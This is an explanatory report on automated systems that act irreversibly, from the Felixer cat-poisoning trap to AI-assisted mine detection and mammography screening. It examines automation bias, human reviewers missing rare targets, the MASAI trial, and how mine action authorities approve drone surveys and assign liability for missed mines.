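The Felixer, an Australian device designed to protect native animals by killing feral cats, takes actions that nobody can reverse. Chambers, Wayne and colleagues (2023) explain in *Felixer™ Grooming Traps For Mesoscale Feral Cat Control* that it measures passing animals with laser sensors, and that newer models also photograph them. If its software classifies an animal as a cat, it squirts a gel containing the poison 1080 onto the animal's side without anyone approving the shot. The cat swallows the poison when it grooms its fur.

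*Effectiveness of the Felixer grooming trap for the control of feral cats* (Moseby, McGregor and Read, 2020) reports a trial of 20 Felixer devices in a fenced 2,600-hectare paddock in South Australia. In six weeks, the devices killed 33 cats, about two-thirds of those in the paddock. That is a good result, especially since the devices leave most passing cats unharmed.

Hall (2023), in a presentation for the conservation charity Bush Heritage, reports a trial in which the devices only took photographs and recorded what they would have done. They classified the cat as a target in 15 of 33 detections (45%). When loaded with poison, they targeted cats in 16 of 52 detections (31%). The difference could easily be due to chance. *Operational field trialling of Felixer™ grooming traps* (Pedler, Read and colleagues, 2024) reports a longer trial in Sturt National Park, where up to nine devices fired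 at between 20.3% and 43.9% of the cats that passed in front of them. The trial periods covered 30 months and 4,642 trap nights.

The device can miss so often and still work because cats come back. If it fires at 31% of passes and each pass is independent, it has an 84% chance of firing at a cat at least once in five passes. In practice, the passes may not be independent, because the device may repeatedly fail to recognise the same unusual cat. But a cat that the device ignores is no more dangerous than it was before, and native animals don't take more risks in the belief that the area is safe.

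Spraying the wrong animal is a more serious error than missing a target, so the developers can accept many misses to avoid it. Hall reports that the devices targeted a fox in one of eight detections. Foxes are also an introduced predator in Australia, so land managers may not regret that mistake. FAME's *Feral cats*, a page by a conservation fund that supported the device's development, says that an earlier version sprayed no quolls, bilbies or bettongs (all native marsupials) at three sites. It doesn't say how many of these animals walked past. If 300 did, the true rate of spraying them could still be as high as 1%, and if only 30 did, it could be nearly 10%.

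Before their trial, Moseby and colleagues set a limit of less than 5% "non-target activations". The number of errors such a limit allows depends heavily on the denominator. Suppose 100 cats and 2,000 other animals walk past, and the device sprays 40 of the cats. If the limit is 5% of all animals sprayed, the device can spray about two other animals. If the limit is 5% of the other animals that pass, it can spray 100, more than twice the number of cats sprayed. A rule limiting a demolition machine to 5% false alarms would be ambiguous in the same way.

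The Felixer can also fail to kill a cat it sprays. FAME mentions a cat that survived two sprays from one device. The developers thought that it had been more than three metres away and had not received a full dose. They knew it had survived only because it wore a tracking collar, since the device cannot check whether a cat has died.

Researchers introduced the poison gradually. DBCA's *Felixer trials in the southern jarrah forest* (2023), a report from Western Australia's conservation department, describes how they first tested the device on numbats, which are small marsupials, in pens and then in the field without poison. Hall says the risk assessment and permits for her trial took 12 months. Pedler and colleagues consider the device safe at intensively managed conservation sites, but expensive and prone to technical faults. Read co-wrote both field studies and helped develop the device,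 so independent trials would be stronger evidence.

### Do explosives meet the same conditions?

The two systems were acceptable for somewhat different reasons. In the software contest, the organisers had planted the flaws themselves, could test patches automatically, and could discard bad ones. The Felixer's shots cannot be undone, and the device has no automatic check of the result. But each shot affects only one animal a few metres away, and before loading the poison, researchers could find out what the device would have sprayed.

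Disposing of explosives is irreversible once the charge has gone off. Until then, an operator can still cancel the detonation, though retrieving a charge from beside a mine may be dangerous.

The harm can be limited in some places. If a machine blows up a piece of scrap in a closed minefield with nobody nearby, the result is a crater, some fragments and some residue. That may be acceptable if it keeps deminers away from the real mines, but it would not be in a town or beside a water main. Whether the harm stays limited also depends on the largest munition that could be present. If software mistakes the exposed end of a large shell for a small mine, a cordon sized for the mine will be too narrow. The machine, or a person watching it, also has to be sure that no one has walked inside the cordon. A shell can throw fragments for hundreds of metres, whereas a Felixer can spray accurately over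 only three or four.

Testers can check one part of the process, the machine's choice of targets, against what is actually in the ground without setting off any explosions. They can plant inert targets, as with blind seeds, or copy the trials in which the Felixer ran without poison. The machine would record which objects it would have destroyed but leave them in place. Crews would then dig up those objects and a sample of the ones it had passed over.

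A test with inert mines would not show how well the machine destroys mines, because inert ones cannot explode or burn out. Testers need live munitions on a firing range to measure that. By the calculation used earlier for detectors, showing that disposal fails less than 1% of the time takes 299 attempts without a failure. Large shells, plastic mines and corroded submunitions would each need their own tests, since a charge that destroys one may only crack another.

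An automatic check of the result is the hardest condition to meet. The contest's organisers could run the same input through a patched program as often as they liked, but a mine can be destroyed only once. A loud explosion is good evidence that the mine detonated if the mine is much larger than the charge. Without such an explosion, a camera can show the surface but not what remains in the soil, and a metal detector will respond even to the fragments of a destroyed mine. Burning leaves more to examine, because an inspector can recognise the empty casing, but a person or robot has to get close enough to see that it is empty.

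Even a perfect check of each explosion would cover only the objects the machine had chosen to destroy. The Binghamton model that was usually right when it marked a mine found only 14% of the mines. If a drone destroyed everything that model marked, the operators would see a high success rate, but most of the mines would still be there. The organisers of the software contest had planted all 63 flaws, so they knew the systems had missed nine. In a real minefield, someone would still have to search for the remaining mines because nobody would know how many there were.

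## What can a human reviewer catch?

Having a person check each alarm before a machine or a crew acts on it can prevent needless explosions, but it cannot catch mines the machine missed, because the reviewer only checks places where the machine raised an alarm. The reviewer can also make detection worse by mistaking a real mine for a leaf and cancelling the alarm. If a machine finds 80% of the mines and the reviewer approves 95% of those, together they find 76%.

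A reviewer can find the machine's misses only by looking at what it did not flag. What the reviewer finds depends on how much of that material they check and whether they have already seen the machine's result.

### Four ways to share a search

Suppose a drone takes 20,000 photographs of a field, and 100 of them show one mine each. The software finds 80 of the mines and also flags 920 harmless objects, each in a different photograph. A person who searches a photograph without help finds a mine in it 70% of the time. A person who checks an alarm recognises a real mine 95% of the time. (All these figures are invented.)

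| Arrangement | Mines found (of 100) | Photographs a person searches in full |
|---|---|---|
| The person checks the alarms | 76 | 0 |
| The person searches first, then checks what the software adds | 93 | 20,000 |
| Both search independently, and any mark counts | 94 | 20,000 |
| The person checks the alarms and a random 5% of the unflagged photographs | 77 | 950 |

When the person searches first, they find 70 of the 100 mines. The software marks 24 of the other 30, and the person accepts about 23 of those. When both search independently, they miss only six mines, but a crew has to visit every false alarm that either raises. A third person could settle the disagreements but might dismiss some real mines.

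As with two detectors, these gains assume that the person and the software miss different mines. In the worst case, the person finds nothing that the software missed, and the figures of 93 and 94 fall to about 80. None of the four arrangements finds a buried mine that leaves no trace in the photographs.

Checking a random sample hardly changes the number of mines found, but it is the only part of that arrangement that can show how many mines the software misses.

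### People miss what they rarely see

The 70% in the example is probably too high, because people are worse at finding things that are rarely present, which psychologists call the low-prevalence effect. In *Rare targets are often missed in visual search* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005), volunteers looked for tools among other objects on a noisy background. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one. When only 1% did, they missed 30%, according to a summary in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. When the same laboratory used realistic X-ray pictures of baggage in 2007, people missed 20% of the targets when half of the pictures contained one and 46% when only 2% did.

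Some of these misses are slips. In easy searches, people get used to answering "nothing there" and do so before they have taken in what they saw. They often correct the mistake if they get the chance. In harder searches, a chance to correct the answer does not help, according to the review of earlier experiments in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016).

Trained screeners also miss more threats when threats are rare. In *Prevalence effects in newly trained airport checkpoint screeners* (2013), Wolfe, Brunelli and colleagues gave American screeners five sets of bags to inspect. Guns, knives and bombs were rare in every set except the fourth. According to Scientific American's *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect*, the screeners did better in the fourth set and kept some of the improvement when threats became rare again. Practice may explain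 part of the improvement, since the screeners had already inspected three sets.

The best evidence from real work comes from an American hospital. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, inserted 100 old mammograms, half of them with cancer, into the normal workload of 14 radiologists over nine months. This raised the share of cancers from about 0.3% to 1%, and no radiologist reported noticing that a case did not belong. The radiologists missed 30% of the inserted cancers. Later, six of them read all 100 cases in one sitting, knowing that it was a study, and missed 12%. All six found the same seven of the 15 cancers that had been missed in the clinic.

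The study session and the clinic differed in more than prevalence. In the study session, a false alarm did not send a healthy woman for more tests, so the radiologists may have been readier to raise one. They raised false alarms for 27% of the healthy cases in the study session and 20% in the clinic, though this difference could be chance. Still, they missed more in the clinic, even though they had more reason to be careful there because they believed the patients were waiting for an answer.

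A rise in misses together with a fall in false alarms suggests that searchers raise their threshold when targets are rare. This can be sensible, since under the cost rule described earlier, a team in Herat should demand stronger evidence before digging than a team in Cambodia. But a reviewer who unknowingly raises the threshold undermines a programme that has promised a fixed detection rate.

*Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats*, a review, reports that people also look at fewer of the objects in each picture as targets become rarer. Studies cited in *Presenting segmented images in a rapid serial visual presentation stream* attribute 24 to 36% of missed targets in mammography to radiologists not searching the part of the image that contained them. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people and blame mind wandering for most misses of rare targets,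 as the title of their paper states (*Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*).

One kind of target can be rare even if targets in general are not. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* describes records from a baggage-screening game with 78 forbidden items. Players found 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. Some of the rare items may also have been harder to recognise because players had rarely seen them. A reviewer who sees PFM-1 mines all day could miss an unusual fuze for the same reasons.

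This makes misses harder to find than the table suggests. In the example, 8% of the alarms are mines, so a person who checks alarms sees one fairly often. A person who searches every photograph finds a mine in at most one out of 200. The reviewer has to be most alert when searching the photographs that the software did not flag, where only about one in 950 contains a mine.

### Relying on an aid that is wrong

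In many systems, the person searches the whole image with the software's marks already showing, so the two searches are not separate. People may then follow the software even when it is wrong, which psychologists call automation bias. In laboratory searches of mammograms, Kunar, Watson and colleagues (2017) found that correct marks reduced misses, while wrong ones increased misses and false alarms.

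Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, tested ten readers from Britain's NHS breast screening programme, who had a median of 14 years' experience. Each read 60 mammograms without help, then read them again six weeks later with AI marks. The test included 14 cancers that the software had missed. Readers detected a median of 71% of these cancers without the software and 39% with it.

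With the software, the readers correctly passed a median of 39% of the 14 harmless cases it had wrongly flagged, up from 21% without it. Its false alarms therefore did not make the readers more likely to recall these cases, but they still wrongly recalled most of them. The cases were evidently confusing for people too, since the readers had also recalled most of them without the software's marks.

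The software was wrong in almost half of the 60 cases, a far higher share than a reader would meet in a clinic. Readers who are used to software that is nearly always right might trust it more than these did. The researchers acknowledged other limitations, including their use of a single vendor's software and the readers' limited experience with AI aids (Hall, 2026, *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*). The readers also always read the mammograms unaided first, though a second look would more likely have helped than harmed.

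Eye tracking partly explains the large fall in detection. For the cancers that the software had missed, readers' eyes settled on 0.44 points per second, down from 0.47. That change is small compared with the fall in detection, so readers may also have looked at some of the cancers and dismissed them because the software had not marked them.

An aid can narrow a reviewer's search and still improve the result. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were better at telling which had cancer when they used AI. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display* summarises the study as showing that, with AI, they looked at the lesions for longer and covered less of the breast. This trade-off is worthwhile if the software has marked the right place.

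Whether the aid helps overall depends on how much it misses. Suppose software misses 10 of 100 cancers, and readers behave as Taib's did on those 10. They will find 3.9 of them instead of the 7.1 they would have found without help, a loss of 3.2. The aid makes up for this if it raises detection of the other 90 by about four percentage points, which seems achievable. Now suppose that people searching for mines behaved the same way with the D-FINE model, which missed 64% of the mines in American photographs. In every 100 mines, they would miss about 20 that they would have found without the model. If they would have found 71% of the other 36 without help, finding all of them with the model would add only about 10, so they would find more mines without it.

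Experience can protect reviewers from false alarms. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers looked at brain scans, some with a harmless feature that the AI had marked as an aneurysm. Inexperienced readers rated 19 of 30 such readings as unremarkable without the AI but only 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers rated 19 of 30 as unremarkable both times. Taib's readers were also experienced, but their experience did not protect them from the software's misses.

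### The MASAI trial

Researchers can rarely count what people and software working together missed during real work. They could in Sweden's Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence (MASAI) trial, because missed breast cancers often become apparent within a couple of years. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernstrom and Josefsson, 2026) reports the main result.

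Between April 2021 and December 2022, the researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to two groups. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the other group, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10. The software also helped them spot suspicious areas. The researchers then counted interval cancers, which are diagnosed after a clear screening and before the next one, or within two years of a woman's last scheduled screening.

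| | With AI | Two radiologists |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

(The first row comes from *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, an expert panel's position paper.)

The panel also reports that the software reduced the radiologists' reading by 44%. Reading every mammogram only once would have saved 50%, so the software must have sent roughly one in eight to a second radiologist.

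The trial is strong evidence that the savings did not cause many more misses, but weaker evidence that the software reduced them. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 35% lower to 18% higher. The researchers had decided beforehand to accept a rate up to 20% higher, so the top of the interval was just within their limit.

Sensitivity improved significantly, mostly because radiologists found more cancers at screening. Sensitivity is the number of cancers found at screening divided by that number plus the interval cancers, so for the AI group it is 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55), or 80.5%. Screening found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group, but that group had only 0.2 fewer interval cancers per 1,000. Some of the remaining 1.2 would probably have appeared at the next screening or later, and some might never have harmed anyone. The expert panel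 favours the first explanation, because most of the extra cancers were small and invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. Finding those early is a benefit, but it is different from catching cancers that would otherwise have surfaced within two years.

A radiologist also looked at every mammogram in the trial, and the software determined how many people would look. The trial's result therefore does not support having people check only the alarms. The German calculation by Eisemann and colleagues does not support this either, because radiologists there could still find cancers in the examinations tagged as normal.

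Data from Norway suggest which cancers would get only one reading under the MASAI rule. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* reports that the version used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to only 45% of interval cancers. A newer version raised the first figure to 93.5% but left the second almost unchanged, at 44.5%.

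Not all interval cancers are misses. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI* (Subelack, Morant and colleagues, 2025), radiologists re-examined the screening mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. Only 37 (31%) showed visible signs of cancer. In the others, the tumour may have been invisible or grown afterwards.

### Why minefields have no interval cancers

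A mine that hurts someone after clearance would often be clearer evidence of a miss than a cancer found after screening, because a tumour may have grown since the screening. But a tumour usually becomes apparent, whereas a mine can lie unnoticed for decades unless someone disturbs it. The Swedish researchers also knew which method had produced each woman's result. After a mine accident, investigators may struggle to establish whether the victim was inside the cleared area, let alone which person or program dismissed the signal.

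There would also be too few accidents to compare clearance methods. Suppose researchers randomly assigned minefields to two methods, with 1,000 mines in each group, and each method missed 5%, or 50 mines. If each missed mine had a 1% chance per year of causing an accident, there would be about one accident per group in two years. MASAI had roughly 82 interval cancers in one group and 93 in the other, and still could not establish which method missed fewer cancers.

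Researchers could dig up all the land afterwards, as ESTCP did with detected objects on American ranges, but this would take the labour that the new method was meant to save.

### Keeping reviewers alert

Airports try to counter the low-prevalence effect with threat image projection, in which the X-ray machine inserts pictures of weapons or bombs into scans of real luggage. The pictures serve as blind seeds. They make threats seem more common, and supervisors can count how many of them the screener misses.

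Laboratory experiments support part of the idea. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven remedies that Wolfe and other researchers tried, including slower responses and a second searcher. Only one helped people find rare targets: a burst of frequent targets with feedback on each answer. The experiment added ten bursts of 40 images to 1,000 ordinary ones, which increased the work by 40%. False alarms also rose, and Chen and Howe report that the effect of a burst wears off within a few dozen images.

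The fake targets also have to resemble the real ones. In the experiments that Chen and Howe review, people found a rare tool more often if other tools appeared frequently, but frequent water bottles did not help them find a rare gun. Adding fake large metal mines to photographs may therefore do little to keep a reviewer alert to small plastic ones.

Chen and Howe tested whether fake targets could replace a second reader. In one condition, two people independently searched each image, with real targets in 4% of them, and a third settled disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image and spent the time saved on extra images that all contained a fake target, which raised the share of images with targets to 44%. Other people reviewed the alarms. With simulated tumours, the second method produced more correct detections but also more false alarms, and people were about equally good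 at telling targets from harmless objects with either method. Chen and Howe concluded that the second method was not worth a clinical trial.

That conclusion fits breast screening better than mine clearance. The fake targets mainly made people readier to raise an alarm, much like lowering a classifier's threshold. This can be desirable where a miss is thousands of times worse than a false alarm. However, the participants were young volunteers in a laboratory, and neither this experiment nor the work on bursts measured the effect of threat image projection at a working checkpoint.

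Evidence is mixed on whether a second reader helps. Chen and Howe cite the baggage experiments as showing that two searchers tend to miss the same targets. *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort* (Cymek, 2024) found a large benefit when volunteers looked for the letter E in noisy images that imitated mammograms. People working alone found 40% of the targets, and pairs who could not see each other's marks found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected if their misses were independent. Pairs also raised nearly twice as many false alarms, though only about three in 320 images.

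Both results can be right. Cymek's volunteers worked under time pressure, and each target was found by at least one of them, so misses probably depended a lot on where each person happened to look. A second person helps less with a target that nearly everyone overlooks.

In a second experiment, Cymek showed the second inspector marks that supposedly came from a partner. The marks were correct for the first 240 images, then stopped, although targets kept appearing. After the marks stopped, second inspectors found 34% of the targets and people working alone found 36%, a difference that was not significant. This is more encouraging than the result for Taib's readers, but a reviewer who finds about a third of the targets would still be a poor safety check.

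Hiding the software's marks until the person has finished searching may reduce automation bias. In a 2022 laboratory experiment, people who searched first and then saw the marks missed fewer targets than people who saw them from the start, with no more false alarms. When people could choose whether to see the marks, they did so in only 34% of trials, so making the marks optional loses much of the benefit. In other experiments, a strong warning about the software's errors reduced over-reliance, and people missed fewer targets when the software marked possible cancers but never labeled an image clear.

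A screening programme can also keep the human and AI searches separate. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes ScreenTrustCAD, a trial in which two radiologists read each mammogram without seeing the AI's result. Any examination above a set AI score went to a joint discussion, even if neither radiologist had picked it out. The researchers found this better than conventional reading, but it saves no reading time.

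In two recent experiments with about 100 people each, people missed more targets when targets were rare if they learned after every display whether they had been right. Without that feedback, rarity had no reliable effect. One explanation is that people learn from constant feedback how rare the targets are. Deminers get this kind of feedback every time they dig up a piece of scrap. Planting targets can counter this effect if supervisors tell operators which ones they missed.

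### What it costs to check a sample

Reviewer time limits how much a programme can do. Suppose a person checks the alarms and a random 5% of the unflagged photographs, spending 10 seconds on each alarm and 30 seconds searching each whole photograph.

| Task | Number | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Check alarms | 1,000 | 2.8 hours |
| Search unflagged photographs | 950 | 7.9 hours |
| Total | | 10.7 hours |

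This saves a lot of time, since searching all 20,000 photographs would take 167 hours. It is still more than a day's work, because nobody can search well for hours on end. Speed, Silva and colleagues (2015) report that American airport screeners spent at most 30 minutes at a time on the X-ray, although nobody seemed to know where that limit came from. Under the same limit, the review would take 22 sessions. Hurrying is risky, as Cymek's solo searchers spent about eight seconds on each image and missed most of the targets.

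The software missed 20 mines in this example, and the sample will contain one of them on average. If the reviewer has a 70% chance of spotting each mine in the photographs they search, there is a 49% chance that they will find none. For a 95% chance of finding at least one, they would have to search about 20% of the unflagged photographs, which would take 32 hours.

As with validation digs, reviewing the photographs that scored just below the threshold would find more mines per hour than reviewing a random sample. A breast screening trial, *AI-based selection of individuals for supplemental MRI in population-based breast cancer screening*, similarly selects women whose mammograms looked clear but whose AI scores were in the top 6.9%, and randomly offers some of them an MRI scan. But a sample chosen by score cannot be scaled up to estimate all the misses, so that estimate also requires some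 random checks.

The estimate of how many mines the software missed depends on how well the reviewer searches. If the reviewer detects 70% of the mines present and finds one in the 5% sample, the best estimate is 1 ÷ (0.05 × 0.70), or about 29. If the reviewer detects only 40% because mines are rare, the estimate is 50.

A supervisor could measure that rate by mixing in 50 photographs with known mines. This would add 25 minutes and raise the share of photographs with a mine from about 0.1% to 5%, which might also keep the reviewer more alert. Mines that the software had missed on other sites would work best, since easy ones would overstate how well the reviewer searches.

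## Who decides that an area is safe, and who answers for a miss?

A reviewer can estimate how many mines the software missed, but the national mine action authority usually decides whether few enough remain for people to farm the land. This authority is a government body, often a committee of several ministries. If a country has none, the UN or another international body may do some or all of the work of one.

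Authorities write their own national standards, usually by adapting the International Mine Action Standards (IMAS). For example, the Sri Lanka National Mine Action Centre's *SLNMAS 04* (2024) draws on IMAS to set the country's minimum requirements and "reasonable efforts". A new edition of IMAS 07.11, the international standard on land release, replaced the 2019 text in January 2026, but national standards written before then, including Sri Lanka's, are based on the older one.

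### From accreditation to handover

Under the 2019 text, the authority first accredits each demining organisation by confirming that its staff, equipment and procedures are good enough for the work. It then monitors the teams in the field. It may also inspect the land after the work is finished, though UNMAS did not consider this necessary in every case. The organisation records what it found and did, where and when, and consults nearby residents before it hands the land over.

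GICHD's *Integrating Liability into Land Release Frameworks* describes a typical handover in which local authorities and landowners sign a certificate and take the land back under stated terms, such as the depth of clearance. A family that later digs a well deeper than that will reach ground that nobody claims to have cleared.

After handover, the authority should check that people are using the land and give them a way to report anything they find. If ordnance turns up, the authority can list the area as hazardous again, send a team and investigate the decision to release the land.

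The new edition changes the basis for the decision. A member of the group that drafted it told a conference in April that authorities now release land because the evidence meets national criteria, whichever activity produced it (summarised in UNMAS's *29th International Meeting of Mine Action National Directors and United Nations Advisers*, 2026). A drone survey can therefore count for as much as a search on foot if the evidence is equally good.

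### What counts as "all reasonable effort"?

The 2019 text explains "all reasonable effort" in two ways. In one, an organisation has done enough when spending more would be "unreasonable in relation to the results expected". In the other, it has done enough when its work could be expected to have found any contamination that was there.

The two definitions can conflict. In Herat, HALO's teams searched 43 hectares and found six mines. An authority could decide that searching the next 43 hectares would cost too much to find so few mines, and the first definition might allow it to stop. Under the second, it could not release the land until somebody had searched it well enough to find a mine if one were there. IMAS's *Technical Note 07.11/03* (2021) gives both aims, to spend resources wisely and to let people use the land safely. LMAC, Lebanon's mine action centre, puts the safety of land users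 first and efficiency second.

The 2019 text also requires "a sufficiently high level of confidence" that land is free of ordnance, without giving a percentage. The required confidence is the same whether teams have cleared the land or surveyors have cancelled it without a search, but the effort needed to reach it can differ greatly. Suppose an authority accepts a 1% chance that a released field is still mined. If surveyors put the chance at 2% before the search, a search that would detect a minefield half the time is enough. If they put it at 50%, the search has to detect a minefield 99% of the time.

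A light survey can be enough to release a field that was never strongly suspected of containing hazards, but a bad first estimate of the risk can make a weak search look adequate. Rabie and Basto note that non-technical survey relies mostly on what local people remember, and that this knowledge fades as those people move away.

### How military breaching differs

In military breaching, engineers open a lane through a minefield so that troops can cross, often under fire. They may use ploughs, rollers or explosive charges. The commander accepts that some mines may remain, because a slower search could lead to more deaths.

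A missed mine is much more dangerous on farmland than in a lane cleared for a military column. If each vehicle that crosses the lane has a 1% chance of setting off the mine, a column of 20 vehicles has an 18% chance of losing one. A commander might accept that risk to get the column out of artillery range. A farmer who drives a tractor over the same ground 20 times a year would have an 87% chance of setting off the mine within ten years.

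Humanitarian clearance also leaves some risk. UNMAS calls what is left after all reasonable effort "residual risk", and when a government accepts the land, UNMAS takes it to have judged that risk tolerably low. But the farmer has been told that her field is safe, while the soldiers in the column know that the lane may still contain mines. A breached lane therefore needs a proper survey before civilians use it, and a machine that works well for breaching may be far too unreliable for releasing land.

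### What can a drone survey justify?

The 2019 text already let surveyors use a drone photograph of a mine as direct evidence of contamination. Ukraine's 2024 state standard on land release went further by recognising drone and satellite imagery, according to *State standardization now recognizes the use of UAV and satellite imagery*, by the country's Ministry of Defence.

UNMAS reports that the new IMAS edition allows remote sensing to serve as technical survey "when properly trialed". Technical survey is one way to release land, so drone images can now help to release land as well as find mines.

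The 2019 text has a useful test for a survey that finds nothing. The work must be such that it "could reasonably have been expected to find evidence of contamination" if there had been any. Photographs of bare ground can pass this test for butterfly mines on the surface, but not for buried mines.

Whether a radar is good enough to show that an area is safe can depend on how many mines the surveyors expect. The drone-borne radar in *A Comparative Evaluation of UAV-Based Remote Sensing and Geophysical Techniques* found 18.2% of the buried plastic items. In a field with 20 such mines, it would have a 98% chance of detecting at least one, assuming that the misses were independent and that analysts could tell a mine from a false alarm. If the field held only one mine, the chance would be 18%. The radar might therefore be good enough to rule out a dense minefield, but not to rule out a lone stray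 mine.

Once a survey has found a mine, the standard becomes much stricter. The team must then be able to find and remove all the contamination within the specified limits, and it cannot do that with a radar that misses four mines out of five.

People still disagree about whether a drone survey alone can ever be enough. Rabie Al Jawashi, founder of the Libyan demining group Free Fields, told the April conference that this question, and the questions of accreditation and minimum training, had been open since the group first tried drones in 2016.

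### Why authorities struggle to approve new tools

Rabie and Basto found in their June 2026 review that authorities struggle to approve remote sensors because there is no commonly accepted test protocol for them. They list metal detectors as the only detection systems with a dedicated protocol in the IMAS framework, and it dates from 2003. Developers also tend to test only a sensor's technical performance and do little work on how a survey team should use it.

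An authority that receives an application for a drone system therefore has to design its own trial, trust the seller's results or refuse. Refusing can be sensible. The Binghamton model did well in its ordinary test but missed most of the mines in new photographs, so an authority that had approved it on the ordinary test alone could have released fields that still contained mines. Residents cannot check the software, so they depend on the authority to do it.

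But people keep living beside minefields while the authority waits for better evidence. James Cowan, HALO's chief executive, told the April conference that far too many countries will miss their treaty deadlines for clearance at the present pace. HALO's workforce had fallen from about 11,500 to 7,500 in less than 18 months. Cowan described the new standard as "a permission structure" that lets authorities act on evidence and cancel land that does not need clearing.

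Officials have a reason to be more cautious about drone surveys than residents might want. If an official approves a survey that misses a mine, investigators can trace any resulting accident to that approval. But hardly anyone will connect an official's refusal to a child stepping on a mine in a field still waiting for clearance, so the official is unlikely to have to justify the refusal, whether or not it was right.

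The authority would struggle to justify delaying approval if a team will use drones only to look for unknown minefields, but it has a much stronger case for delay if land would come off the list when the drones find nothing.

Importing equipment also causes some of the delay. In its report on a 2025 innovation conference in Luxembourg, GICHD cites a Swiss demining foundation's experience that importing an off-the-shelf drone and its sensors can take two to three years. GICHD also insists in the report that international standards "do not create bottlenecks for innovation". That is hard to reconcile with Rabie and Basto's finding a year later, unless the bottleneck is the lack of an agreed test rather than the standards themselves.

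An agreed test would still need local trials. At the Luxembourg conference, HALO and the Libyan Mine Action Center said that operators and authorities have to test demining machines together at each site. Software needs local trials at least as much, because models can do very badly on unfamiliar ground. A common protocol could set the number of targets, how long they stay in the ground and how testers score the results, while letting each country choose the mines and terrain.

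### Gasser's case against using AI too early

In a 2024 editorial, *What Can Artificial Intelligence Offer Humanitarian Mine Action?*, Gasser asks whether readers would walk on land that an unproven technology had declared safe. Gasser is a consultant who has worked on demining technology since the 1990s, when research funders spent nearly $1 billion with few results in the field. He sees the same exaggerated claims in the promotion of drones and AI.

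He accepts that a drone with AI can find a few types of mine on the surface more than 95% of the time, but he calls it a "monumental task" to get from there to near-perfect detection of buried and unknown mines in varied terrain. He wants researchers and demining organisations to use standardised training data and to agree on what counts as success before a trial starts. Independent specialists in both demining and AI should, he argues, then scrutinise the trials. He would reject AI for detecting individual mines until extensive results show that it is reliable "beyond reasonable doubt".

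Agreeing on the criteria beforehand matters because almost any trial can look successful afterwards. Dstl, for example, called the British Army's trial in Essex a success without publishing a detection rate. Gasser also wants trials to separate failures of the sensor, the software and the training data, because each needs a different fix.

Some of his argument is weaker. He supports his warning about false but plausible answers with error rates of 3 to 16% from tests of large language models, which are little evidence of how software that looks for mines in photographs will perform. He also asks that AI meet the same safety criteria as manual clearance, which is fair, but proof beyond reasonable doubt is a stricter standard. Nobody has established how many mines human deminers miss in the field.

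The developers and operators at the Luxembourg conference made the opposing case, though not in direct response to Gasser. According to GICHD, Norwegian People's Aid found in Ukraine that drone photographs work well for finding small items on the surface where plants are sparse and low, and that AI can speed up the identification of hazardous areas. ISS Africa (2025) also argues that airborne sensors and AI could greatly speed up land release while funding is falling.

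Claims of accuracy can be loose, even in a project that won an award at the conference. The Cambodian Mine Action Centre and the research company NEC Laboratories Europe trained a model on roads, rivers, population and past mine finds to predict where surveyors should look. They report over 90% agreement with real mine locations. That figure means little without the share of land that the model marked as dangerous, because a map that marked all of Cambodia would agree with 100% of the locations. The partners were still validating the system in the field.

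The two sides are closer than they seem. Gasser supports using AI for planning, reports, translation and training. He objects most strongly to AI that detects individual mines, but most operators want to use AI for survey. Alex Nikulin, one of the Binghamton researchers, told the conference that it was important to be able to stop what does not work.

They would disagree more sharply about releasing land because an AI survey found nothing, which the new standard could allow. People would then walk on that land, and a missed mine would be just as dangerous as one missed during clearance. Gasser's demand for independent trials is hard to rebut in that case, however useful the software may be for finding minefields.

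### Who is liable when a mine turns up?

The treaties that ban anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions oblige states to clear their land, but do not address who is liable for an accident afterwards. Under the 2019 IMAS text, the state has the main responsibility and should accept liability for victims even on land that teams have cleared or cancelled.

In principle, a demining organisation is not liable for a missed mine if an investigation shows that it followed the agreed process. It is liable if the mine caused an accident and investigators find, for example, gross negligence, wilful breaches of the national standard or work it was not accredited to do.

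National rules differ. GICHD compares four of them.

| Country and date of rule | Who answers for a missed mine |
|---|---|
| Jordan, 2009 | The government, once its authority has formally accepted the land |
| Laos, 2007 | The operator must clear the land again if an investigation shows that it did not meet the standard. National law governs any compensation |
| Lebanon, 2020 | The operator, if an independent investigation finds misconduct or a failure to follow the process. Otherwise, the remaining risk counts as tolerable |
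| Mozambique, 2002 | The operator remains responsible for its work, subject to national law and its contract |

Jordan's rule lets operators finish a job without worrying about claims decades later. It also gives them less reason to care about the land afterward, which may be why Jordan requires internal and external quality reports before handover. Mozambique's rule gives operators more reason to be careful, but also more reason to avoid unfamiliar tools. GICHD warns that fear of claims can make people reluctant to accept land at all.

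Under Lebanon's rule, if a farmer lost a leg on released land and everyone had followed the process, no operator would be liable. She would need just as much help as if someone had been negligent, but whether she got it would depend on the country's provisions for victims, which GICHD advises authorities to clarify in advance.

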